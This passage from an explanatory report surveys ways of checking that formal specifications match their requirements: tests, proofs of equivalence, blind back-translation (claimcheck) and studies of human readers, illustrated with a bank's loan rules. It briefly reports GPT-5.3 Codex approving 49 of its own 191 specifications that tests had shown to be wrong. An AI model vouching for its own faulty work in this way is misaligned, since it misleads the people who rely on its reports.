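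Each problem has 234 test cases on average. Many come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's solutions. The best AI model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of problems. Two other leading models did so on 57.8% and 51.1%, and three models with downloadable weights did so on 21.5% to 25.5%. Newer models would probably do better.

Tests of a specification need to include cases it should reject. GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications passed all the "accept" tests on 77% of problems, but passed all four kinds of test on only 58%. When the same model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. It also solved, in Python, 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

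Passing the tests is only evidence of faithfulness, because an untested case might fail. Agarwal and colleagues found that measured success fell as they added tests, though each extra test made less difference.

Lean adds a complication, because a computer cannot directly run a predicate that begins "for every number". Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuxSpec*, solve this by pairing such a predicate with one that runs, and proving that the two agree. The bank already has a pair like this for R2, `reviewedFirst` and `okFrom`. An engineer can run `okFrom` on the history that defeated the first attempt at R2:

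```lean
example : ¬ okFrom [] [.applied 1, .applied 2, .reviewed 1,
    .refused 1, .refused 2] := by
  simp [okFrom]
```

Wang and colleagues had AI models write specifications of this kind for 3,037 programming problems. Test results also gave them a training signal that was easy to obtain. With four attempts per problem, the share of specification tasks their larger model solved rose from 14.3% to 84.3%, as judged by tests and AI reviewers.

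The project also gives a rare measure of what each check misses. All 3,037 specifications had passed their tests and the AI reviewers. Trying to prove that the paired predicates agreed then exposed errors in 31 of them, mostly in the predicate that never ran. Experts also read 300 of the problems closely and found errors in 21. In nine of the 300, both predicates contained the same misunderstanding, which no proof of agreement could have revealed.

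Existing software contains many tests that resemble specifications. A property-based test runs a function on many random inputs and checks that a stated property holds every time. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,413 of these tests from public Python projects and used AI agents to translate them into Lean. The agents succeeded for 2,623 tests and produced 9,415 Lean specifications, because many tests have several translations. Part of the motivation was that AI safety proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI depend on verifying software.

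Here the original requirement is computer code, so ambiguous English should be less of a problem, but some translations still went wrong. When an agent could not determine a function's return type, it sometimes used a type with only one value. Any two results are then equal, so a theorem stating that the function returns the right result is trivially true. Dougherty and colleagues filter out these translations. They also score how well the structure of each translation matches the original test, with a median of 0.65, but warn that a high score does not guarantee the same meaning. In 41% of the samples, the Lean version of the function is only a placeholder.

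### Comparing two formalisations

Another check is to have two people or AI systems formalise a requirement separately and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. In the CLEVER audit, this exposed most of the flawed specifications, while trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half. Earlier work that tested the specifications on randomly generated inputs had flagged only 18 entries.

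A failed equivalence check does not show which version is wrong, or whether either is. Two versions can also be equivalent and both wrong, because their authors made the same mistake. In the audit, three of the AI-written specifications matched a flawed reference because they reproduced its error.

Liu and colleagues' tool, Monty, translates English statements about Java programs into formal ones, and uses disagreements between candidate translations to work out what the writer meant. It generates several candidates, drops those that match the English poorly, and tests the rest on the program. It then keeps the best candidate that holds and the best one that fails. If both seem plausible, it finds a specific case on which they differ and shows it to the user. At the bank, the case might be an applicant with three missed payments, and the user would say whether the rule is meant to refuse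 her.

Monty raised a small model's accuracy from 75% to 91.6% on one set of problems and from 64% to 85% on another. In these experiments, a program with access to the right answer stood in for the user. A bank employee might hesitate or answer inconsistently, but a question about one applicant is still much easier than a question about a formula.

### Translating back into English

Somebody can also translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original requirement. `refusedAndReason` translates to "every applicant is refused and has a reason", and almost anyone at the bank would notice the error.

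Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language works best if the translator does not know what the statement is supposed to mean. Amster and colleagues built claimcheck on this principle. One AI model describes the formal statement without seeing the requirement, and a second compares that description with the requirement without seeing the formal statement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last. The first model described the specification accurately, and the second spotted the difference.

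Their benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq and Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. In about a third of the pairs, they rewrote the formal statement without changing its meaning, so a model could not do well just by noticing edits. The scores below average two percentages, the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected:

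| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The system caught fewer of the unfaithful statements when the describing model was given the requirement, presumably because this biased the descriptions towards the requirement.

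Most of claimcheck's advantage in the averages comes from accepting more of the faithful statements. In Lean, it caught only 88.4% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. This difference matters for safety. For a bank where missed errors are worse than false alarms, it might be better to use the single model, or both.

The method also helps strong models less. Gemini 3.7 Flash already scored between 91 and 95 when it saw only the two texts, and a version of claimcheck barely improved on its score with the list. Amster and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison on AI-written Lean statements, in which back-translation did worse than showing a model both texts. The statements in their own benchmark are all short, and a specification that depends on thousands of lines of definitions would be much harder to describe in a paragraph.

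### How well people read specifications

The most obvious check is to have a person read the formal statement, but people often misjudge what it guarantees. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people recruited from the general public and from formal methods research groups. The participants read the rules that a team of robots would follow in a game of capture the flag, written in a temporal logic, and had to decide whether the rules guaranteed a win. They were right 45% of the time on average, while random guessing among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%.

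Participants in a study by Siu and colleagues tended to accept whatever specification they saw. They usually recognised the valid ones, but more often than not they missed that a set of rules could lead to a loss. Those who knew formal methods did a little better, but were overconfident. Rewriting the formulas in words or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such specifications easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone but its own authors. In Foy's *The Illusion of Understanding* (2023), Siu suggests that researchers confuse having a precise meaning with being understandable.

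Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found the same bias among programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written statement about its output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct statements but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. They were equally confident either way, and experience made no measurable difference. For one function, 90% of the people who saw an incorrect statement accepted it. The function returns the items that two lists have in common, each listed once, but the statement wrongly kept duplicates.

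Plain-English explanations did not help overall. People given explanations that left out a condition were less accurate than people given exact ones, and more confident than people given none. This need not contradict the claimcheck results, because claimcheck's second model sees only the explanation, whereas the programmers also had the code. A useful follow-up would test whether people do better with the blind description alone.

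In *Viverra* (2026), crowdworkers seemed to answer questions about C programs faster and more accurately when they had notes that a tool had proved true. But each question was about a fact stated in one of the notes, and nobody had to judge whether a note matched what the programmer wanted.

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud. When the participants rejected a statement, they usually worked through a specific counterexample. They were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition. So a bank that wants employees to review its predicates should probably give them applicants and histories to judge instead of formulas.

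### Cases that nobody has agreed on

All these checks would help the bank with its original five requirements, since an engineer can also misplace a bracket in a definition of harm. Most of the checks, though, need somebody who already knows the right answer. Codeforces has an official program that decides whether an output is correct, and an auditor can usually tell whether a refusal came before its review, but nobody has an equivalent way to judge what is "fair" or "harmless".

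Somebody who thinks like ProPublica would label the loan program unfair because it refuses a larger share of the men who would have repaid than of the women. Somebody who thinks like Northpointe would label it fair because its flags are equally reliable for both groups. The program's label in a test suite would therefore depend on which of them wrote the suite. Back-translation does not help either. `parity` translates into "the program approves men and women at the same rate", which matches R4 perfectly but does not show whether R4 is the right standard.

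Philosophers already test definitions of harm on cases such as the heart attack before the cannonball and the golf clubs that Batman keeps. A predicate for harm should give the accepted verdicts on these cases, but passing such tests would not check the bank's causal model.

The bank could start with cases that nearly everybody agrees on. A program that approves every man and refuses every woman is unfair by almost any standard, so a predicate that accepts it as fair is wrong. But `blind` and `parity` both reject that program, so it does not help the bank choose between them. The program that approves everybody from the barracks postcode does help. It ignores sex, so `blind` accepts it, but it approves far more men than women, so `parity` rejects it. Before the bank can use that program as a test, somebody has to decide whether it is fair.
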